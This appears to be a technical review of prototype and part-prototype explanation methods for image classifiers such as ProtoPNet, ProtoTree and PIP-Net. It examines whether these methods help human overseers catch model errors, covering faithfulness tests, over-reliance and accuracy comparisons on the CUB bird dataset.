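# Prototype and Part-Based Explanations as Tools for Human Oversight of AI

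## What prototype explanations are and what an overseer needs from them

A prototype explanation explains an AI model's decision by showing earlier examples, or parts of examples, that resemble the new case. Researchers have developed the idea mainly for image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, usually using pictures of birds. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the best-known model of this kind. One illustration in the paper pairs a photograph of a Florida jay with the three stored image patches closest to it by the network's measure. All three patches show wings from training photographs of Florida jays, and the matching region of the new photograph is also a wing.

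Suppose a person looking at that screen must accept or override the answer. The screen shows the name "Florida jay" and three pictures of wings, and the person does not know whether the name is right. If it is, the wings look like good evidence. But some stored patch is always closest, whatever the photograph, so the screen would also show three patches beside a wrong name, and they might look almost as good. Whether such explanations help people catch a model's errors, or mainly persuade them to accept its answers, depends on how easily people can tell the two cases apart.

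### Whole cases, parts, and where the examples come from

A prototype is a stored example, or part of one, that a model compares with new cases to classify them. The oldest methods compare whole cases. A nearest-neighbour classifier searches its entire training set for the few cases most similar to the new one and adopts their majority label. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey of open problems in the field, notes that this search is slow and that the nearest cases may be poor representatives of their class. Prototype methods instead learn a small set of typical cases and compare new ones only with those.

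An example-based, or case-based, explanation shows whole past cases similar to the new one, but a single best match can miss relevant similarities to other cases. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) illustrates this with recipes. A strawberry cheesecake resembles a plain cheesecake in one respect and strawberry pancakes with sauce in another, so matching it to only one would miss the other resemblance. The same is true of photographs, so a part-prototype network classifies an image by how closely its regions match stored image parts. It measures closeness in latent space, the space of internal number vectors in which the network represents images, and turns each distance into a similarity score.

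Example-based tools also differ in whether the model uses the examples to make its decision. ProtoPNet computes its answer from the similarity scores. Other tools leave a trained model unchanged and look up training cases to show beside its output. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, describe several such tools and stress that the result depends on where the tool measures distance. Distances between raw inputs reveal something about the data but little about the model, while distances in the model's latent space at least depend on the model.

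Part-prototypes are no longer limited to models that decide by them, nor are add-on tools limited to whole cases. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) cites recent work that splits the final stage of an already trained classifier into part-prototypes while keeping its accuracy. An overseer who sees patches therefore cannot infer from them how the model reached its answer, and has to ask whoever built the model.

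### Why people expected these explanations to help

Prototype explanations appeal partly because research suggests that skilled people also decide by comparing new cases with typical ones. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015), which describes an early prototype method, cites field research on fire officers, who match a new situation to typical cases in which a certain action usually works. Chen and colleagues draw the same parallel with radiologists, who compare a suspected tumour with images of prototypical tumours. More recently, Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, recommend prototype models for medicine partly because clinicians often recall prototypical cases when they make judgments.

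The analogy supports explaining by example in general more than it supports any particular explanation. A radiologist chooses which old case to consult and knows which of its features matters, whereas a person overseeing a classifier sees cases selected by the network, using a measure of similarity that nobody can determine from the images.

The other argument concerns honesty. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to the common practice of explaining an opaque model by building a second one. If the second model agrees with the first 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. A prototype network needs no second model because its explanations, Rudin writes, "are the actual computations of the model".

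That is a strong claim, and it needs testing like any other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that inherent interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise", and they would hold such models to the same tests as explanations added afterwards. An obvious place to look for problems is the procedure that translates the vectors the network computes with into the photographs a person sees.

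### Judging one answer and auditing a whole model

Rudin gives two main reasons for wanting an interpretable model, high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, and they correspond to two different jobs for an overseer.

In the first job, a person judges one decision. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, describes a setting in which a user sees an image, the model's prediction and an explanation, then decides whether the prediction is correct. The jay example is one such case. The person may have a minute and has to judge this photograph, however good the model is on average.

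Auditing a whole model takes longer. Before anyone relies on the model, the auditor looks through its stored prototypes and asks whether each is a sound reason for its class. *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives the example of a network trained on mammograms that has learned a prototype of text, perhaps a doctor's notes or a patient number left on some of the training images. Such a prototype is a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not a sound reason for it. The auditor can reject it without knowing any patient's correct diagnosis. However, even a sound set of prototypes does not guarantee that the model will handle a new image correctly.

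Success at one job is therefore weak evidence of success at the other. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) is one of the sharpest critiques of explanations as an aid to decisions, but it addresses only single decisions and acknowledges that an account of the model's reasoning may well be useful for debugging.

### Over-reliance and confirmation bias

For single decisions, the most important failure is over-reliance, which means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting an answer that is right. Overall accuracy can hide both. For example, a person who identifies 60% of birds correctly alone might work with a model that is right 80% of the time. If an explanation persuades this person to accept every answer, their accuracy rises by 20 points even though they catch none of the model's errors. Fok and Weld make this point about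 a group of studies in which explanations improved people's results. In each study, the model was much better than the people, so the gain may have come from blind trust.

Better measures track what people do when they and the model disagree. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, describes one approach that uses two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people keep their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. Someone who always accepts the AI's answer scores a perfect 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR. RSR is the more relevant ratio for oversight, though it covers only AI errors that the person could have avoided alone.

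One cause of over-reliance is confirmation bias, which here means the tendency to read an explanation as support for the prediction it accompanies. Someone who has just read "Florida jay" looks at the wing patches for features that match the name. Kim and colleagues saw signs of this in their participants, who tended to believe predictions that came with explanations, including wrong ones. Fok and Weld also mention another possible cause, that people barely engage with explanations, in which case a better picture would change little.

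Some researchers treat persuasiveness as a merit. Poché and colleagues cite user studies in which similar examples were more convincing than other kinds of explanation, and say that such examples should reassure the user about the model's decision. That reassurance is useful to an overseer only when the decision is right.

### Three conditions

A prototype explanation can be relied on to help someone judge a decision only if it meets three conditions:

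- The explanation shows what the model used. The usual name for this is faithfulness, and it comes in degrees.
- People see the similarity that the model reports. Where they do not, there is a similarity gap, a mismatch between what the model scores as similar and what people see as similar.
- People can use the explanation to tell right answers from wrong ones.

An explanation can be faithful and still mislead people about why the model found two things similar. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round. The model matched them on shape, but a person looking at the pair concludes that it matched them on colour. The comparison did drive the model's decision, but a picture does not indicate which of its qualities mattered. Good design does not guarantee that people and the model will judge similarity in the same way. *ProtoSSL* (2026), which applies prototypes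 to electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), treats this agreement as something researchers must measure for each model.

People can also see the similarity that the model shows and still be unable to judge its answer. For example, two species of sparrow may have much the same head. If the network picks the wrong species and shows a head patch as its reason, the person will correctly agree that the heads look alike but still get the bird wrong, because the resemblance does not rule out the other species.

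Fok and Weld argue that this happens because an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. If a program draws a path to show that the maze can be solved, a person can check the path in seconds without solving the maze. A matching wing patch is much weaker proof, because checking it properly requires knowing which other species have that wing. They add that verification is a matter of degree and depends on who is looking, so an experienced birdwatcher, who knows more about the alternatives, might be able to verify more from the patch than a novice.

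Studies often test one condition but not the next. To evaluate *DisParQ* (2026), a method that finds part concepts in large pre-trained vision models, researchers asked 120 people 42 questions each. Half the questions asked how consistent the pictures of a single prototype were. The other half showed a prototype beside a new image with four lettered regions and asked which region matched it. The correct answer was the region the model had picked. These matching questions are a sensible test of whether people judge similarity as the model does. But no question asked people to spot a wrong classification, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that they could catch the model's errors.

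The conditions do not strictly build on one another, because an explanation could in principle help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose "explanation" highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with it, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Good user performance therefore does not prove that an explanation is faithful. Such help would also be fragile, since nobody would know why it worked or when it might stop.

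For an audit, the last condition is instead that the auditor can tell a sound prototype from a shortcut. This again requires that the picture shows what the model uses and that a person can recognise it.

### The bird photographs, and what lies beyond them

Much of the evidence rests on one collection of images, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues describe 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, which they gathered from Flickr and had online crowd workers filter. Each photograph is labelled with a box around the bird, the positions of up to 15 body parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes such as belly colour. Researchers can use the part positions to check whether a prototype that seems to stand for a wing consistently matches wings.

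Birds also suit experiments on people. Even expert birdwatchers can barely tell some of the species apart, and Kim and colleagues chose the task because most participants cannot rely on prior knowledge and have to use the explanation. This makes the explanation's effect easier to isolate, but the setting differs from a hospital, where the overseer has years of training and may disagree with the model for good reasons.

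The CUB data also have faults. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of fine-grained visual classification (telling apart very similar categories), reports that about 4% of the CUB labels are wrong and uses corrected labels to build a cleaner version. If the errors are spread evenly, about 230 of the 5,794 test photographs are mislabeled, and a participant who rightly rejects the model's answer on one of them may be marked wrong. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that its images overlap with ImageNet, a large general collection commonly used to pre-train networks. ProtoPNet starts from layers pre-trained on ImageNet, so its accuracy on CUB may be somewhat inflated.

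There is much less research on subjects other than birds. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 papers on part-prototype models from leading venues in *This looks like what?*. Of these, 42 deal with images, four with sequences and two with text; graphs, sound, video, vision-language models and multimodal data have one each. Most of the work concerns images that have exactly one correct label. The researchers list safety and practical use among the open challenges, and found no paper in their survey that addresses them.

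Most of the evidence comes from photographs, but there are exceptions. In the electrocardiogram study, seven final-year medical students rated the prototypes, and *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested prototype explanations of a simulated driving agent on people. These systems still pick from a short list of diagnoses or driving actions. Almost none of the evidence covers large language models, which write open-ended text, or the agents built on them, which carry out long tasks in many steps. Results from bird photographs may not apply to language models and agents, if only because these systems seldom produce a single label that a person could compare with three image patches and accept or reject.

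## How a part-prototype network reaches and explains a decision

ProtoPNet identifies a species by adding up similarity scores. Most later part-prototype networks follow the same procedure but change one or two steps. The procedure determines what an overseer can learn from the pictures a network displays.

### From a photograph to a species

The first stage is the backbone, an ordinary convolutional network for image recognition. In the version Chen and colleagues trained on birds, it turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes roughly one 32-pixel-wide square of the photograph.

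A prototype is a vector of the same length. The network measures the squared distance d² between each prototype and each of the 49 cells, then converts it into a similarity score:

score = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The score is high for close matches and falls towards zero as the distance grows.

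Each prototype's 49 scores form a small map. Stretching this map to the size of the photograph produces the heatmap, which can mark the wrong place. The network keeps only the highest score on the map, so a wing prototype counts once, and the location of its best match doesn't affect how much it counts.

Finally, the network multiplies each prototype's score by a weight for each species, adds up the results, and predicts the species with the highest total. The softmax function turns the totals into probabilities that sum to 1. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each of the 200 species in CUB, so it compares each photograph with 2,000 prototypes and computes 98,000 distances.

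### A worked example

Let ε be 0.0001. A squared distance of 0.01 then gives log(1.01 / 0.0101), or about 4.61. A squared distance of 0.1 gives about 2.40, and a squared distance of 1 gives about 0.69. Now imagine a much smaller network that knows only two species, with three prototypes for each:

| Prototype | Squared distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow, head | 0.01 | 4.61 |
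| Clay-coloured sparrow, wing | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow, breast | 1 | 0.69 |
| Brewer's sparrow, head | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Brewer's sparrow, wing | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Brewer's sparrow, breast | 1 | 0.69 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the totals are 7.70 for the clay-coloured sparrow and 5.49 for Brewer's sparrow. The network therefore predicts "clay-coloured sparrow", with a softmax probability of about 90%.

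With this ε, the highest possible score is about 9.21, and a smaller ε would raise it, so the score of 4.61 can't be read as a percentage. It also doesn't mean "nearly twice as similar" as 2.40, because the squared distance behind it is ten times smaller. In one of Chen and colleagues' own examples, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 and the wing 4.392. A user can tell that the head is the closer match, but has no natural scale for interpreting either score.

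The score is not a probability either. Suppose each prototype also counts against the other species, with a weight of −0.5. The six scores stay the same, but the probability of "clay-coloured sparrow" rises to about 96%.

Suppose the network sees a bird of a third species, and five of the six squared distances are 1 while the Brewer's sparrow head is closer, at 0.1. The totals are now 2.08 and 3.78, both very low, yet the softmax gives "Brewer's sparrow" about 85%. The softmax depends only on the difference between the totals, so it doesn't show that almost nothing matched. A person overseeing the network might notice this if they also saw the raw scores and knew what scores are normal for it.

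In the first example, the two species have identical wing and breast scores and differ only in their head scores. The user can't see this on a screen that shows only the three clay-coloured sparrow patches. To learn why the network chose one species over the other, the user also has to see the runner-up's prototypes.

### How training produces the prototypes

Training has three stages. In the first, the backbone and the prototype vectors change together, while the last layer stays fixed, with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between it and every other species. The training procedure minimises three quantities at once:

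- The classification error is the usual penalty for wrong answers.
- The cluster cost is the squared distance between an image's best-matching cell and the nearest prototype of the correct species, averaged over the training images. Lowering it pulls each image towards at least one prototype of its own species.
- The separation cost is the same kind of distance, measured to the nearest prototype of any wrong species, with a minus sign. Lowering it pushes images away from other species' prototypes.

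All three use only the species labels. The network gets no labels for parts such as wings, and no term in the loss requires the patches close to a prototype to look alike to a person.

After the first stage, a prototype is a vector that isn't tied to any image. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the vector of the nearest cell from any training image of the same species. The prototype is then the network's encoding of a patch in a known photograph. To display the prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge that photograph's similarity map to full size and cut out the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of its values.

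Projection changes the numbers the network computes with, so it could change the answers. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct answer stays correct if the prototypes move only slightly and the winning species leads by a wide enough margin. With ten prototypes per species, this guarantee requires a lead of about 14 points or more in the totals. With three per species, as in the example above, it requires more than 4, but the lead there was only 2.21. The theorem therefore doesn't cover close calls, where an overseer is most needed. In practice, developers measure accuracy again after projection.

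The third stage refits only the last layer. A penalty pushes the weights between each prototype and species other than its own towards zero, to avoid reasoning of the form "this is species A because it does not look like species B", which is hard to show in a picture.

The refit does not always remove reasoning based on negative weights. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, retrained three part-prototype networks under the same conditions. Their ProtoPNet had about one negative weight for every four positive ones on CUB, even though they initialised the weights linking each prototype to other species at zero instead of −0.5. A screen that shows only matches in favour of the answer omits these negative contributions.

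### How many prototypes a person faces

An auditor checking all of ProtoPNet on CUB has to look through 2,000 prototypes, which takes almost 17 hours at half a minute each. Chen and colleagues' pruning procedure automatically removes prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of species, because these usually show background. When Schlinge and colleagues applied it, about 1,892 prototypes remained, so it did little to shorten the audit. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, which they read as a sign that the background prototypes had contributed to the answers. The evidence for that reading is weak, because the drop is smaller than the variation between their runs.

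Judging a single answer takes less work because few prototypes affect each species' score. In the same experiment, an average of 1,348 prototypes reached at least a tenth of the highest score on a given photograph, but most of them had no weight for the winning species. About 99.3% of the last layer's weights were zero, which left around 14 prototypes per species. A complete explanation of one species' total would therefore include about 14 pictures, and a comparison with the runner-up about 28, but the usual screen shows only three to five.

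### Trees and shared prototypes

Arranging prototypes in a decision tree, instead of adding up scores from a long list, can reduce the number needed. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) introduced ProtoTree, which has one prototype at each fork. If the prototype's nearest match in the image lies at distance d, the image goes right with probability exp(−d) and left with the remaining probability. A distance of 0.1 sends 90% of the image's weight to the right, and a distance of 2 sends only 14%. The probability of reaching an end point is the product of the probabilities at each fork along the path. For example, a path that goes right at two forks with distance 0.1, then left at one with distance 2, has probability 0.905 × 0.905 × 0.865, or about 71%. Each end point holds a learned distribution over species, and the prediction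 is the average of these distributions, weighted by path probability.

After training, the tree can send each image down a single path without losing accuracy. On CUB it has about 200 prototypes, and a typical photograph is compared with only eight of them. This design is the most readable for an overseer because the whole model fits on a printed sheet, and someone who finds a wrong answer can follow the path back to the fork that caused it.

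The drawback is that a path can depend on missing features. In Nauta and colleagues' example, the tree identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye. That seems reasonable, but Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, object that a path may consist only of absences. A bird without red feathers, a long beak or wide wings could be a sparrow or many other things. An absence is also harder to check because there is no matching region to look at.

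Rymarczyk and colleagues instead let species share prototypes. Their network, ProtoPool, has a common pool of 202 prototypes for CUB and fills up to ten slots per species from that pool. Each slot starts as a blend of many prototypes, which training gradually narrows to one. An extra penalty keeps a species from using the same prototype twice. The prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler, both largely yellow, can share prototypes of yellow feathers and differ in those for the head and wings.

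ProtoPool also changes how a prototype is scored, by subtracting its average similarity over the whole image from its highest similarity. A prototype that matches everywhere, such as one for plain sky, therefore scores low. In one example from the paper, the highest similarity is 6.10 and the average is 0.52, so the score is 5.58.

Sharing prototypes between species makes the audit ten times shorter and shows which species the network treats as alike. But a shared prototype cannot explain why the network chose one of the species that share it over another. Decisions can also be complicated even when the pool is small. On CUB, Schlinge and colleagues found that about 168 of ProtoPool's 205 prototypes were active on an average photograph, with more than one negative weight for every two positive ones. On an easier dataset with ten kinds of animal, only three or four were active.

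### Keeping prototypes different from one another

The cluster cost is satisfied once a single prototype of the right species is close to the image. It doesn't require the other nine to represent different parts, so they may all represent the same one. Three wing patches for the Florida jay, for example, may amount to one piece of evidence shown three times.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space*, introduce TesNet to reduce duplication among prototypes. One penalty pushes the ten prototype vectors of each species towards being orthogonal (at right angles to one another), and another keeps the sets for different species apart. TesNet measures similarity by how far a cell's vector extends in the prototype's direction, instead of by distance. It still has 2,000 prototypes, so the gain is in variety and accuracy. A user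 may still see what looks like a duplicate, because two orthogonal vectors can stand for qualities that overlap in the picture, such as the colour and texture of the same wing.

Other training goals can also outweigh a penalty. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *This Looks Distinctly Like That* that this usually happens. Late in training, the pressure to classify correctly pulls all the vectors of one species towards a single point, and the prototypes move with them. Their network, AMP, makes orthogonality a constraint that training cannot break, and it drops directions that a species does not need. Most bird photographs end up with about three active prototypes and most car photographs with four. When they removed the constraint, accuracy on CUB fell from 88.4% to 85.2%, so variety seems to improve accuracy as well as help the reader.

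AMP shows the user the training patch that responds most strongly to each direction, but the model still computes with the direction itself. It therefore gives up an advantage of ProtoPNet, which computes with the stored patch's own vector.

### Whether a prototype has to be a real patch

In *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*, Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024) argue that without projection or an equivalent, a prototype is an arbitrary vector with no clear meaning. Showing its nearest neighbours does not fix the problem, because even the nearest patch can be very far away. They criticise ProtoPFormer, an earlier network whose developers left out projection because it lowered accuracy. They suggest that this drop was a sign that the prototypes weren't close to any real patch.

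ProtoViT keeps projection but replaces the convolutional backbone with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small squares and lets information flow between all of them. Each prototype consists of up to four sub-parts. The network matches each sub-part to a different square and requires the matches to lie near one another, so together they can follow the bend of a tail where ProtoPNet would draw a single rectangle around it. The score is the sum of four cosine similarities and ranges from −4 to 4, so it can't be compared directly with a ProtoPNet score.

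The smaller pieces make it clearer which area matched. But a user still faces ten prototypes per species, now with up to 8,000 sub-parts in total. Because a transformer mixes information across the whole image, the vector at one position may also partly describe another position. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and note that deep convolutional networks have the same weakness.

PIP-Net, by contrast, has no prototype vectors. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues start from a possible failure of the earlier designs. Suppose a network must learn that two children in a picture are happy when the picture also contains a sun or a dog. Because both kinds of picture have the same label, the network may learn one prototype for "sun or dog", which no person would recognise as one thing.

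PIP-Net learns its prototypes before it uses any class labels. It takes two versions of the same image patch, altered in ways a person would consider minor, and learns to assign both to the same output channel. Each channel serves as a prototype. The channels' values sum to 1 at every position, so a value of 0.9 means that the patch belongs almost entirely to that channel. The network then learns weights from channels to classes. These weights cannot be negative, and most end up at zero.

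The explanations are short. On CUB, the network uses 495 prototypes, of which about ten are present in a given photograph and four count towards the predicted species. PIP-Net can also abstain. It has no final softmax, so an image in which it detects no prototypes scores near zero for every class. Nauta and colleagues set the thresholds of a cat-and-dog classifier so that it accepted 95% of pet photographs. It then wrongly accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. Abstaining would help with the third-species bird in the worked example, but much less when the network confuses two species it was trained on, because it detects prototypes in photographs of both.

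PIP-Net is open to the argument about real patches, because its pictures are only examples of what activates a channel. The network never compares the new photograph with them, so the user has to infer what the examples have in common. PIP-Net also detects only whether a part is present, so it cannot separate classes that differ only in the number of parts. Its explanations are short partly because of the set-up. When Schlinge and colleagues used a coarser grid and counted every channel above a tenth of the top score, they found about 68 active channels in a photograph.

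### Adding prototypes to models that already exist

All the networks so far retrain their backbone. Much of the work from 2026 instead uses a large pretrained vision model that is frozen, meaning its internal numbers no longer change. *ProtoQuant* (2026) adds a shared list of prototypes to a frozen backbone and extends the approach to ImageNet, where earlier prototype networks had poor accuracy. A developer can switch off a single prototype without retraining. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) uses DINOv3, a general model trained without labels, and defines a prototype as a set of vectors whose size depends on the data, so that it can cover a curved horn. Freezing also reduces the risk of overfitting on small wildlife collections. *DINO-QPM* (2026) uses a related model, DINOv2, and reduces the computation needed for training by computing each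 image's features only once.

There is also a scientific reason to freeze the backbone. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* points out that when the backbone and prototypes learn together, nobody can tell which of them produced a good result. Retraining may even damage useful features. *DisParQ* tested PIP-Net on DINOv2 both ways. The overlap between PIP-Net's parts and labelled object parts was 21.8% with a frozen backbone and 12.5% with PIP-Net's published procedure, which retrains the last layers.

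Adding a new prototype layer to a frozen backbone creates a new classifier, so the prototypes explain that classifier's answers, not those of any earlier classifier that used the backbone. An organisation that wants to supervise a model already in service needs a method that doesn't change the model's answers.

*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) rotates a classifier's internal features so that each channel responds, as far as possible, to one visual concept. It then applies the reverse rotation to the weights of the last layer, which exactly cancels the first rotation and leaves every prediction unchanged. To produce prototypes, it adjusts the prompts of an image generator until the generated pictures strongly activate one channel at a time. Because ProDG needs no training images, it could suit a hospital that cannot release patient images.

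ProDG's explanations may leave out part of the reason for an answer, even when the predictions are identical. ProDG sets negative channel values to zero when choosing which concepts to show, but those values still affect the classifier's total. Its images are also synthetic, so a doctor can't trace one to a patient and check the diagnosis, as is possible in principle with a ProtoPNet prototype.

Researchers have also adapted prototypes to text. Ming and colleagues developed an early version for sequences that uses recurrent networks (mentioned by Chen and colleagues). ProtoryNet is a text classifier that follows "prototype trajectories" (cited by Jia and colleagues).

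### What the designs cost in accuracy

If a classifier that explains its decisions is much less accurate than one that doesn't, the overseer has more errors to catch. When Chen and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate on CUB than the same backbone without prototypes, and it was slightly more accurate with two of the six backbones. The table shows results for single networks on CUB, including recent comparisons by Schlinge and colleagues (2025) and Jia and colleagues (2026). PMG is a strong fine-grained classifier without prototypes.

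| Network | Prototypes on CUB | Earlier papers | 2025 comparison | 2026 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 80.2% | 70.2% | 84.0% |
| ProtoTree | about 200 | 82.2% | – | – |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 85.5% | 67.3% | – |
| TesNet | 2,000 | 82.8% | – | 86.2% |
| PIP-Net | 495 | 84.3% | 74.0% | – |
| ProtoViT | 2,000 | 85.8% | – | – |
| AMP | up to 2,000 | – | – | 88.4% |
| Plain ResNet-50 | none | – | – | 85.1% |
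| PMG | none | – | – | 89.2% |

ProtoPNet scores 70.2% in one comparison and 84.0% in the other, a larger gap than any between two designs within the same column. Both teams used a ResNet-50 backbone, but Jia and colleagues started from one pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs, and Schlinge and colleagues from one pretrained on ImageNet. Schlinge and colleagues also trained on only about half of the images and chose settings without using their separate test set, because they warn that results look too good when the same images are used for both. They expected lower accuracy than in the original papers because they did not use each network's best training procedure. An accuracy figure for a prototype network therefore means little without the backbone, pretraining and data split.

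In the 2026 comparison, using prototypes reduces accuracy on birds only slightly. AMP is more accurate than the plain ResNet-50 and 0.8 points less accurate than PMG. That difference is about 46 test photographs, far fewer than the roughly 230 that probably carry a wrong label. On cars the gap is 1.6 points, 92.0% against 93.6%.

The loss of accuracy can be larger on other datasets. On a set of 158 ImageNet classes, PIP-Net reached 85%, against 91% for the same kind of backbone without prototypes, though its developers had not tuned it for that task. Both recent comparisons also used bird photographs cropped to boxes that people had drawn. When Chen and colleagues trained and tested three ProtoPNets on uncropped photographs, accuracy was between 4 and 6 points lower, at 72.7% to 75.7%. A deployed system that receives uncropped images will probably perform closer to these lower figures, unless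 another model finds the bird first.

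## Checking that the explanation shows what the model used

In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, Nauta and Seifert (2023) regard a part-prototype network's explanations as faithful by design, except that the step that turns latent vectors back into image patches is not guaranteed to be faithful.

Errors in that step can mislead overseers. Someone judging a single answer may accept it because the box is on the beak, and an auditor may reject a sound prototype because its box is on a branch.

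### How a grid of scores becomes a box

ProtoPNet uses bicubic interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the known ones, to enlarge a prototype's 7 by 7 map of scores. It then draws the smallest box around the highest 5% of these values, so if two distant cells have nearly equal scores, the box can cover everything between them.

This method assumes that each cell describes the part of the photograph directly beneath it. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) reject that assumption in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*. A cell's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect its vector, and it grows with every layer because each layer combines neighbouring positions from the one before. In most of the networks in earlier papers, the average receptive field at the prototype layer is 100% of the image. The smallest average, in an older network called VGG19, is about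 70%. A score shown with a box around the beak may therefore also have depended on the tail.

Carmichael and colleagues add that simply rearranging the grid would break the link between its cells and places in the image. If a layer swapped the grid's rows and columns, ProtoPNet's answers would stay the same, but every heatmap would flip across the diagonal. Interpolation makes this harder to notice, because a smooth heatmap looks as if the network had measured the importance of every pixel.

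A receptive field includes every pixel that could have affected a score, even if most had almost no effect. To find out which pixels mattered, researchers have to change them and see how the score changes.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

If a heatmap marks the pixels the model used, blacking them out should destroy the match. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues tested this on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023). They ranked pixels by their importance in the heatmap and blacked out the top ones in steps of 0.1%, up to 2% of the image. At each step they recorded how much of the similarity score remained at the cell that had originally matched best. For comparison, they did the same with a random ranking.

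They also tested two other ways of drawing the heatmap. SmoothGrads measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, averaged over several noisy copies of the image. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which Gautam and colleagues developed for ProtoPNet, starts from the similarity score and works backwards through the network to the pixels. At each layer, it divides the score among the inputs according to how much each contributed. Unlike simple enlargement, both methods use the network's weights.

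The table gives the average share of the score that remained on test photographs, for networks with a ResNet-50 backbone. Lower is better.

| Network and images | Enlarged grid | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 71% | 66% | 61% | 93% |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 88% | 71% | 68% | 94% |
| ProtoTree, uncropped birds | 95% | 82% | 65% | 98% |

For ProtoTree, the standard picture was barely better than a random choice of pixels. To see how this might affect an audit, Xu-Darme and colleagues used the bird outlines supplied with CUB to count patches that lay almost entirely on the background. With the standard method, 51.9% of ProtoTree's patches in test photographs seemed to show background, compared with 0.5% with PRP. An auditor using the standard pictures might have rejected the model for relying on branches when it was actually relying on the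 birds.

A suspicious patch may show what the model used rather than an error in drawing the patch. For a ProtoPNet built on VGG19, the share of background patches fell only from 23.3% to 16.6% with PRP, so that network may really have used the background.

The deletion test also shows that the size of the receptive field can overstate the problem. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, PRP selected less than 2% of a prototype's own training photograph, and blacking out that area reduced the score by over 80% on average. The match depended mostly on a small area, although the whole image could affect it. For ProtoTree, a similar drop required blacking out about 7% of the photograph.

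Anyone with the trained network can redraw its heatmaps with PRP or SmoothGrads, without retraining. But PRP does not always do better than enlarging the grid. Carmichael and colleagues ran the reverse test, in which they started from a random image, restored the original pixels in order of importance, and counted how many it took to recover the score. On a shortened ResNet-18, it took 25.4% of the pixels with PRP and 96.8% with the enlarged grid. On a shortened ResNet-50, it took all of them with PRP and 97.8% with the enlarged grid. They could run the PRP code only on ResNets, although Xu-Darme and colleagues also obtained results with VGG19.

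The deletion test is therefore worth repeating on the network in question, with a random ranking as the baseline. Nauta and Seifert warn of two ways to misread it. If the tester covers only one of a car's four tyres, a tyre prototype will still match the others, so the tester has to cover every good match or, like Xu-Darme and colleagues, watch a single cell. Blacked-out images also look unlike anything in the training set, which alone may lower a score.

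### Changing everything outside the box

A person who sees a box on the beak will usually assume that the rest of the photograph did not affect the score. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each CUB test photograph, they took the prototype with the highest score, drew its box and changed only the pixels outside it. Using projected gradient descent, they found the small changes that would lower the score most, made them, and repeated this 40 times. If the score depended only on what was in the box, these changes would not affect it.

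The table combines their results with later ones from *ProtoQuant*, which applied the same test to newer networks. The shift of the box is the share of the total area covered by the old and new boxes that lies in only one of them.

| Network | Fall in score | Shift of box | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
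| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
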